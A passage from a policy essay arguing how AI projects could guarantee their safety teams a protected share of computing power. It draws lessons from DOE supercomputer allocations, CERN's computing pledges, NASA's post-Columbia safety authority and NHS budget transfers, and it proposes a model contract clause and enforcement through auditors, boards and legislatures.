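The department has changed the shares more than once. INCITE had 80% of the time at the two centers before a revision that Helland presented to the department's advisers in *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy* (2009). In 2019 OLCF delivered roughly 60% to INCITE, 30% to ALCC and 10% to the directors' projects. By 2021, according to OLCF, INCITE still had roughly 60%, but ALCC and the directors' projects each had roughly 20%. In 2023 up to half of the directors' 20% went to the Exascale Computing Project, the department's effort to prepare software for machines like Frontier. ALCC's share returned to 30% in 2024, after that project had finished using Frontier.

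These look more like open policy changes than raids. Outsiders can follow them because the centers publish both the standard shares and the hours delivered. But publication didn't prevent researchers who relied on ALCC in 2021 from losing time to a project that the department considered more urgent.

The wording also gives the department wide discretion. INCITE's call for 2027 again offers a maximum, "up to 60%". DOE Office of Science's *ASCR Allocation Policy* (2017) likewise gives ALCC "up to 30%", and the office's *Call for Proposals* now puts the share at 10% to 30%. The range probably reflects different shares at different centers, since the office's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* lists 30% at Oak Ridge and Argonne and 10% at NERSC. Still, a safety team with a right to "up to 20%" of an AI project's chips could receive 5% without the project breaking its commitment.

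In 2024, the three programs received about 4.1 million node-hours on Argonne's Polaris machine, according to ALCF, the center that runs it. By those figures, INCITE got 62%, ALCC 15% and the directors' projects 23%, so ALCC received half its standard share and the directors' projects more than double theirs. Perhaps ALCC's researchers preferred newer machines, or perhaps the center favored projects it chose itself. An outsider can't tell which from the published hours without also knowing how much time each program requested, which is why DeepShare's score includes demand as well as delivery.

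### Hours that expire

The Department of Energy (DOE) allocates computer hours for a year, whereas a guaranteed share of a common pool applies at each moment. A project can save hours for later, but the department takes some back if the project saves too many. The current year of its ALCC program runs from July 2026 to June 2027, and unused hours are subject to reduction in November and March. Under the March rule in the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 25% of its hours loses half of the remainder, and one that has used between 25% and 50% loses a quarter. A project with a million node-hours would lose 400,000 if it had used 200,000, or 175,000 if it had used 300,000.

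Safety teams might do surprisingly well under this system. Suppose they had 7,300 block-days, enough to run 20 blocks every day for a year, and used only five blocks a day until March 1. By then they would have used 1,215 block-days, about 17% of the total. Leaving aside the November reduction, they would lose half of the remaining 6,085 but could still run almost 25 blocks a day until the end of June. A guaranteed share would limit them to 20 a day, because they couldn't save capacity that others had already used.

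But hours in an account don't guarantee that chips will be available on a particular day. If every team saved its hours for the last months, they would all want the machine at once. The reductions discourage this and let the department give idle time to projects that can use it. A research leader can ask for an exemption in writing, and officials decide case by case. If the same arrangement applied to safety teams waiting for a late checkpoint, whoever granted exemptions would have a good deal of power over those teams.

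Under INCITE's looser rule, the centers may reassign time from a project that is using far too little, after discussing it with the lead researcher. INCITE also awards all its time at the start of the year, so a team with an urgent new idea has to apply to one of the other programs.

### Computing that countries pledge to CERN

Four experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest particle accelerator, depend on computers in many countries, linked in the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG). Each country pledges processing and storage for the coming year. WLCG set a deadline of September 14, 2026, for the 2027 pledges.

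A group of outside experts first examines what the experiments say they need. *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group Report* (Sinervo, 2024) lists members from Europe and North America, including one from CERN. Their review can reduce a request: in spring 2026, according to WLCG, the experiments ATLAS and LHCb were happy with the outcome, while CMS and ALICE faced some cuts, mostly to disk storage. An AI project could have a similar group judge how many chips its safety teams need, rather than trust that judgment to a manager with a release date to meet.

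The grid's operators then compare delivery with the pledges. *NT1 2025Q2 Status Report* (Wadenstein, 2025) charts a target, two years of pledges, installed capacity and used capacity for the Nordic countries and their partners. From these figures, a reader can tell whether a country pledged too little, pledged enough but didn't install it, or installed machines that sat idle. A reader who saw only the percentage of the pledge delivered would miss the first problem, since a country can reach 100% by pledging less.

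Installed machines may do little useful work, even though an ordinary inventory would count them as delivered. Wadenstein reports that ALICE sometimes had too few jobs to fill the Nordic clusters, and that a compatibility problem in Sweden was making jobs fail for reasons nobody had worked out. A new Swedish cluster could probably deliver another 25% once engineers fixed a data transfer fault.

Even counting the hours delivered is difficult. ALICE-USA's *ALICE USA Status Report* (2026) compares two records of the computing that American sites delivered in one month. ALICE's monitoring system counted 13.6 million hours, while the grid's accounting system counted 2.7 times as many, 36.5 million. If the sites had owed 30 million hours, they would have delivered 45% of that by ALICE's count and 122% by the grid's. At Oak Ridge the two records differed by less than 5%, so almost all of the disagreement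 came from the sites in Berkeley. Having two independent counts exposed the problem. If a safety team relied on a single count from the scheduler's operators, a similar error could go unnoticed for a long time.

The pledges seem to work well. WLCG says in a 2023 strategy document that sites have generally exceeded their agreed targets for availability and reliability, while total capacity has grown more than tenfold. This is the operators' own judgment, and it is more about whether the machines were running than whether every country met its pledge. A country could still withdraw support by pledging less for the next year. ALICE's American sites also depend on other people's allocations. Their 2026 award on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at NERSC, was only 50,000 node-hours, well below the previous year's, although ALICE still needed computing.

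### Money that managers can't reach, and money they can

The closest parallel to a safety team that doubts its own project comes from NASA's space shuttle program. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers never obtained any.

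In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the safety organization depended on the shuttle program for its resources and could not carry out detailed analyses independently. The board called for a separate technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's schedule or costs.

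NASA set up such an authority and then reorganized it within a few years. Under the later system, engineering and safety officials have a separate reporting line from program managers, and the programs they oversee don't control their funding. If the two sides disagree, the dispute can go up to NASA's administrator, who makes the final decision.

In June 2006 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, used that power when he decided to launch the shuttle Discovery over the objections of the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety. Both opposed the launch because foam could still come off parts of the shuttle's fuel tank. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but one safe flight is little evidence of how large the risk was.

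Outsiders knew about the disagreement because the officials recorded their objections and Griffin defended his decision publicly. The reform gave safety staff funding that the program could not cut and a formal way to object, though not a veto, so that the person who accepted the risk had to do so openly. Safety teams with protected chips would be in a similar position if they could also present their findings to whoever approved a release.

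A protected budget can fail even when an outside body must approve any change, as happened in England's National Health Service. The government gives the health department separate budgets for capital, such as buildings and scanners, and for running costs, such as wages and medicines. The department needs the Treasury's agreement to move money from capital to running costs. It moved about £4.3 billion between 2014–15 and 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament.

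Hospitals were running deficits and had to pay for wages and medicines that year, but they could delay replacing a roof. The Treasury agreed to the transfers because refusing would have meant finding more money or letting services deteriorate immediately. By 2024, when the surgeon Ara Darzi reviewed the health service for the government, the maintenance backlog had passed £11 billion. The transfers were only part of the cause, since the capital budget was already low before them.

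The transfers continued for five years even though they appeared in official accounts where anyone could find them. This weakens the argument that visibility alone protects a reservation. It also shows that requiring an outsider's consent works only if the outsider doesn't share the leaders' reasons for breaking the promise. For example, a minister who wanted an AI project to overtake a foreign rival would be a poor choice to protect its safety budget.

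### Where the comparison fails

A weather forecast has a deadline every day, and the public can see when it is late or badly wrong. Monitoring is somewhat similar in its urgency, and evaluations have a deadline if a release has to wait for them. Alignment research on future models often has no deadline and no visible failures. Hospital maintenance is similar, but surveyors can estimate the cost of fixing a leaking roof. Nobody can calculate the backlog of alignment research in the same way, so a project could neglect it for years without any published figure getting worse.

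Most of the protected work in these programs also doesn't threaten anyone. Astronomy results from Frontier won't delay the Energy Department's other projects, and particle physics results won't embarrass the country that supplied the computers. Good delivery figures from these programs therefore probably overstate how well leaders would treat researchers who might tell them to stop. NASA is the exception, and its administrator overruled the safety officials within a few years of the reform.

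INCITE's share was low in 2023 because its teams were slow to use a new machine and other programs took the spare time, so that year wasn't a test of a severe shortage either. The center could make up the hours later without stopping anyone's most important work, but in an AI project, making up a safety team's hours during a shortage might mean interrupting the main training run.

These programs plan by the year, but a single AI project might change much faster. Suppose it made a yearly pledge of a fixed number of blocks, as countries do to CERN. If its computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the pledge would be a much smaller share of the total by the time it expired, even if the project kept it in full.

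## Mixed arrangements and the terms of a guarantee

A project can use a mixed arrangement, giving its safety teams both their own computers and a guaranteed share of the common pool, because different kinds of safety work need different kinds of protection. The teams control a small cluster for evaluations and sensitive tests, and use their share of the pool for larger experiments. They lend out idle chips from both.

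In the 100-block project, the safety teams might control five blocks outright and be guaranteed 15 of the other 95. This arrangement is safer written as a single entitlement to 20% of all the project's chips, with the pool supplying whatever the dedicated cluster doesn't. If the project doubles to 200 blocks, the safety teams are entitled to 40, and the pool has to supply 35 of them until somebody enlarges the cluster.

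Five blocks would be enough for most tests. If each block holds 100 H200 chips, the five together have enough memory to load 62 copies of the trillion-weight model at 8 bits, or to fine-tune all the weights of four copies at once. A project that already builds isolated clusters for security could give one to the safety teams at little extra cost. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on such clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

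### A normal month

Suppose evaluators use two of the dedicated blocks on ordinary days, and other safety researchers use six of the guaranteed ones. On day 13 of a 28-day month, a new checkpoint needs 70 block-days of evaluation. The evaluators take all five dedicated blocks, recall the nine guaranteed blocks that other teams are borrowing, and borrow 21 more that happen to be free. With 35 blocks, they finish in two days. The nine recalled blocks then go to a two-week alignment run.

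| Days | Dedicated blocks in use (of 5) | Guaranteed blocks in use (of 15) | Extra blocks borrowed | Blocks lent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 13–14 | 5 | 15 | 21 | 0 |
| 15–28 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

Over the month, the safety teams use 374 of their 560 block-days, lend the other 186 and borrow 42. If they had a separate 20-block cluster that never lent its chips, those 186 block-days, or 6.6% of the project's computing, would be idle. In the mixed arrangement, the project might refuse to lend the five dedicated blocks, since it would have to clean the machines after every dangerous test. That would leave only 78 block-days idle, or 2.8%.

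Without the 21 blocks that others had left free, the evaluators would have needed five days, or three and a half if the other safety researchers had also stopped work. So in this case the mixed arrangement is never slower than a 20-block cluster, as long as the guarantee holds.

### The same month in a shortage

Now suppose a foreign project catches up, and the leaders want every available chip for their main training run. They suspend seven of the 15 guaranteed blocks for two weeks, and no other team has blocks to spare. The checkpoint arrives during those two weeks.

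| Arrangement | Blocks the leaders take | Blocks left for safety | Time for 70 block-days of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 guaranteed | 20 | 0 | Not until the shortage ends |
| 5 dedicated, 15 guaranteed | 15 | 5 | 14 days |
| 5 dedicated, 15 guaranteed | 7 | 13 | 5.4 days |
| 20 dedicated | 0 | 20 | 3.5 days |

The table assumes that leaders leave dedicated machines alone, which is the main reason for having them. If they do, even a small cluster means that the evaluators can always run some tests. They can start with the most urgent, and the project can't plausibly say that it had no machines for those tests.

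The alignment run does much worse. It needs nine blocks and the guarantee now supplies eight, so it has to stop even if all other safety work in the pool stops. The mixed arrangement gives its strongest protection to evaluations, which leaders already have some reason to protect if a release has to wait for the results. Research on how to align later models, the kind of work OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lacked the chips to do, depends on the guarantee. Leaders might find the guarantee easier to break if they can point out that the safety teams still have their own cluster.

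A project that takes this danger seriously could put the nine-block run on dedicated machines too, making a cluster of 14 blocks. Whether the extra protection is worth the extra idle time depends on how likely the leaders are to take the chips and how much the lost research matters.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule illustrates how these considerations trade off. Its inputs are invented, and it does not come from a published model.

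Let a block of capability work be worth 1 and a block of safety work be worth *w*. The safety teams have enough work to keep their blocks busy for a fraction *u* of the time. Leaders reallocate a fraction *q* of that time to capability work if the blocks are a share of the pool, and a smaller fraction *d* if they are dedicated.

On a dedicated block, the safety teams keep 1 − *d* of their time, capability teams use the part that leaders take away, and the idle time produces nothing:

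*value if dedicated* = *u*[(1 − *d*)*w* + *d*]

In the pool, the safety teams keep only 1 − *q* of their time, but capability teams also use the time that would have been idle:

*value in the pool* = *u*[(1 − *q*)*w* + *q*] + (1 − *u*)

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves *u*(*q* − *d*)(*w* − 1) − (1 − *u*). Dedication therefore pays when

(*w* − 1)(*q* − *d*)*u* > 1 − *u*

The left side is the gain from safety work that would otherwise have lost its chips, and the right side is the capability work those chips could have done while they sat idle.

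In the earlier example of a 20-block cluster with 16 blocks busy, *u* = 0.8. If dedication saves 40% of the safety work, then *q* − *d* = 0.4. The left side is then 0.32(*w* − 1) and the right side is 0.2, so dedication is worthwhile if *w* is above about 1.63. If the safety teams lend out three quarters of the idle time usefully, the waste falls to 0.05 and the threshold for *w* falls to about 1.16. The earlier estimate of eviction losses gave roughly the same fraction for lent blocks.

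The result is sensitive to *u*. In the normal month, the evaluators' five blocks are busy only 44% of the time, so *w* must exceed about 4.1 without lending, or 1.8 with it. If leaders would take chips from a dedicated cluster as often as from the pool, *q* − *d* is zero and no value of *w* is high enough.

The rule also explains why a project might dedicate some blocks and not others. Safety teams presumably run their most important work first, so *w* falls as they get more blocks. With the logarithmic formula used earlier for the leader who wanted to give safety 20 blocks, the value of one more block of safety work relative to capability work is

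*w* = (100 − *x*)/(4*x*)

where *x* is the number of blocks that safety already has. This is 4.75 at five blocks and exactly 1 at 20. If *u* is 0.8 and *q* − *d* is 0.4 throughout, dedication pays for about the first 13 blocks and the pool is better for the rest. Somebody who puts more weight on safety than this leader does would dedicate more.

### Why nobody knows the inputs

Utilization (*u*) is the easiest input to measure, but it depends on habits and rules as well as the amount of work. Wang and colleagues found that the GPUs in their university cluster were computing 19.8% of the time on average over one week. Groups used up their fixed quotas in daytime bursts and then left the chips idle. Safety teams with a new cluster might do the same until they had enough automated work to keep the chips busy overnight.

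The loss under a pool share (*q*) could be almost any size. On Frontier in 2023, a year without serious conflict, INCITE received 23% less than its standard share. Superalignment never had a guaranteed share, and its loss may have been nine tenths or very little, depending on how one reads OpenAI's pledge. The scheduler probably accounts for little of *q*, and large, lasting losses are more likely to come from people's decisions. When Wang and colleagues simulated periods in which teams' guaranteed demand exceeded the whole cluster's capacity, the worst-served team's smoothed score fell to 0.72, but scores recovered about a quarter of a second after the overload ended.

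There is even less evidence about the loss from dedicated machines (*d*). NOAA's forecasters have kept their dedicated machines for many years, but nobody else at NOAA needed them to keep up with a competitor.

The value of safety work (*w*) is partly a moral judgment and partly a guess about danger. In Gan's baseline, early, customer-funded safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points, but the cut is only 11 points if full-speed development is a third as likely to end in catastrophe. People who disagree only about that danger could therefore differ by a factor of two about what the research achieves. A single *w* also can't represent both safety compute taken from customers and safety compute taken from capability research, which Gan treats separately. Taking compute from capability research delays more capable models and the services they would provide, but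 it also gives safety research more time.

It can also change from one month to the next. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. During such a delay, the chips meant for pretraining are worth less to the capability teams, so *w* rises. People who think that faster capability work is harmful would not count idle chips as a loss, so for them dedication is the better choice whenever *q* is greater than *d*.

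Lending may make these estimates worse by raising *d*. If a capability team borrows three blocks from the safety cluster every day for six months, it will plan its work around them. Recalling them then looks like a cut to that team's computing, and leaders who would never have seized the cluster may decline to return part of it.

Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1 without lending. If lending raises *d* to 0.4, the difference between *q* and *d* shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, and the break-even value of *w* returns to 1.63, the same as with no lending. The more valuable the safety work is, the smaller the rise in *d* that is worth risking. With *u* = 0.8 and three quarters of idle time lent usefully, lending is worthwhile at *w* = 2 only if it raises *d* by less than 19 percentage points. At *w* = 5 the limit is under five points. A project could reduce the risk by ending every loan after a day or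 two and rotating the borrowers so that no team comes to depend on the chips.

### The terms that decide whether a guarantee binds

A promise of "20% for safety" leaves at least nine things open, and leaders can keep the words while changing any of them.

The most basic term of a guarantee is its unit of measure. If a project uses 60 blocks of chips to serve models and 40 for research, a fifth of its research chips is eight blocks, while a fifth of all its chips is 20. The guarantee should count the chip-hours that the safety teams could actually have used, including those on rented chips, and should apply separately to each generation of chip.

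The period over which the guarantee is measured matters just as much. Even in DeepShare's physical test, teams got less than 95% of their due about 7% of the time, which would be about 50 hours in a 30-day month. These shortfalls would be a nuisance if they were spread over the month, but if they all came right after a new checkpoint, they would cover the whole two days that the evaluators needed. Measuring each team's share weekly would catch most such cases, but the guarantee should also set a daily minimum for times when a decision depends on pending test results.

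A definition of safety work is harder to write because so much research serves both purposes. Excluding a few large items is easier. For example, if monitoring for the project's customers comes out of the budget for serving them, it can't crowd out alignment research as the number of customers grows. Someone outside the safety teams also needs to own the definition and check a sample of the jobs those teams label as safety work.

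The terms for preemption should specify how quickly borrowers must give up the computers and how large a job they can run on them. A guarantee of model access should specify which models it covers, the level of access, and the deadline for providing it.

The power to suspend the guarantee is probably its most important term. A guarantee that nobody can suspend is unrealistic, because a project may face an emergency, and leaders who have no lawful way to take chips may take them unlawfully. But whoever wants the chips should not decide whether to suspend the guarantee, and any suspension should end automatically unless somebody renews it.

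A project has less reason to suspend the guarantee if it must later return the computing time it takes. In the shortage above, the project owes the safety teams seven blocks for 14 days, or 98 block-days. If its computing power doubles before it returns them, 98 block-days will be half as large a share of the total as when it took them. The amount owed should therefore grow with the project, to 196 block-days in this case. Some extra is also reasonable, because a result that arrives after a release is less useful than one that arrives before it.

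Usage records let other people check whether a project keeps to these terms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, alongside measures of AI-led research and of how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic includes a snapshot of its own figures and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures. A single project could publish the percentage of its computing power that went to safety while keeping the total secret. The record should show how much computing power safety teams requested as well as how much they received.

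### A model clause

A founding agreement might combine these terms as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Amount.** The safety teams receive 20% of the project's chip-hours each week, for each generation of chip. This includes a dedicated cluster of at least 5% of all chips. The common pool supplies the rest.
2. **Use.** The safety teams use these chips for alignment research and for testing models. The project pays for the monitoring of models in use from a separate budget.
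3. **Lending.** Borrowers return chips within one hour of a request. No loan lasts longer than two days.
4. **Models.** The safety teams receive each checkpoint that the project tests or uses within 24 hours, with permission to read its internal values and fine-tune it.
5. **Suspension.** Only the board's safety committee may suspend the guarantee. It may suspend up to half of the pool share for up to 14 days, twice a year, and must give its reasons in writing. It may not suspend the dedicated cluster.
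6. **Repayment.** Within 60 days, the project repays the same share of its computing power, plus a quarter.
7. **Settings.** Any change to the safety teams' quota or preemption rules needs the consent of the safety teams and the auditor. An emergency change expires after 72 hours.
8. **Records.** The project reports requests, deliveries and suspensions to the auditor every week, and publishes the percentages every three months.
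9. **Breach.** If deliveries fall below 95% of the amount due for two weeks in a row without a valid suspension, the project starts no new large training run until it has repaid the shortfall.

The suspension clause would let the leaders take at most 196 of the safety teams' 7,300 block-days a year, or 2.7%, and they would have to return them. But they could time the suspensions for the two weeks before each major release. A stricter version would forbid suspension while evaluators are testing a model that awaits a decision, though leaders would object that an emergency could arise then.

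The ninth term is meant to make the penalty automatic. It gives the head of capability work a personal reason to make sure the safety teams get their chips, but also a reason to dispute every figure in the record, so the project needs someone with the authority to settle disputes.

### Who could enforce it

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, is one example of how companies might divide enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

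None of these layers covers how a company divides its chips, but a guarantee of safety compute could use the same route from internal team to auditor to board. The accord's weaknesses would matter too, since it creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called it "morally binding". According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

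Officials have since added dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. These commitments are useful because outsiders can check whether the companies meet them, although the board review is only an aim.

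An outside auditor could do most of the checking for a compute guarantee. To find mislabeled work, for example, it could examine 50 randomly chosen block-hours charged to safety. If 10% of the time really went to capability work, the sample would have a 99.5% chance of including some of it. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 64%. The auditor should sample block-hours rather than jobs, because a sample of jobs could easily miss one large training run among hundreds of small evaluations.

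Auditors have already made measurements inside an AI company that should be harder than counting chip-hours. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models at well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. But an auditor can only report what it finds. A single project would also be the auditor's only client of that kind, so an auditor that lost access could not examine a competitor instead. Someone other than the project's management should therefore appoint and pay the auditor, for a fixed term.

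Unlike an auditor, a board committee can give orders to management. The committee's weakness is that directors want the project to succeed, and much of what they know comes from the people they oversee. It may also be slow. The first board reviews under the accord are due about four months after the signing, while the suspension in the shortage example lasts two weeks. A committee that controls suspensions needs a member on call who can answer within a day, and a rule that an unanswered request counts as refused. It should also hear directly from the safety teams before it decides.

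In an international project, the member states could enforce the guarantee from outside. They could require a two-thirds vote for any suspension longer than two weeks. With ten equal members, seven would have to agree, so any four could block a suspension. Some might have good reason to, especially those that would share the danger from an unsafe model but expect little of the profit. Others would want results as badly as the project's leaders do, and members could trade their votes for something unrelated. Governments also vote too slowly to stop someone from briefly taking the safety teams' share, so this power suits long suspensions and permanent changes to the guarantee.

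A national project has no member states, but its legislature could put the guarantee into the law that creates the project. In his November essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for a related law for AI companies. WPXI reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations, evaluators with "employee-like access", and a block on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. A legislature could treat a broken compute guarantee as a failure to make those improvements, so that a breach would trigger the block. It could also repeal the guarantee, though it would normally have to do so in public.

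All these bodies act after somebody has noticed a problem, so control of the scheduler's settings matters most in the first few hours. The software could reject any change to the safety quota that lacks the required consent, and restore the old quota 72 hours after an emergency change. It would also immediately copy each change to a log on the auditor's machines, where the project's administrators couldn't delete it.

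An administrator with full access could still disable these protections, but only deliberately, and the log would either stop or record the change. If the auditor treats a gap in the log as a breach until the project explains it, leaders gain little by switching the log off.
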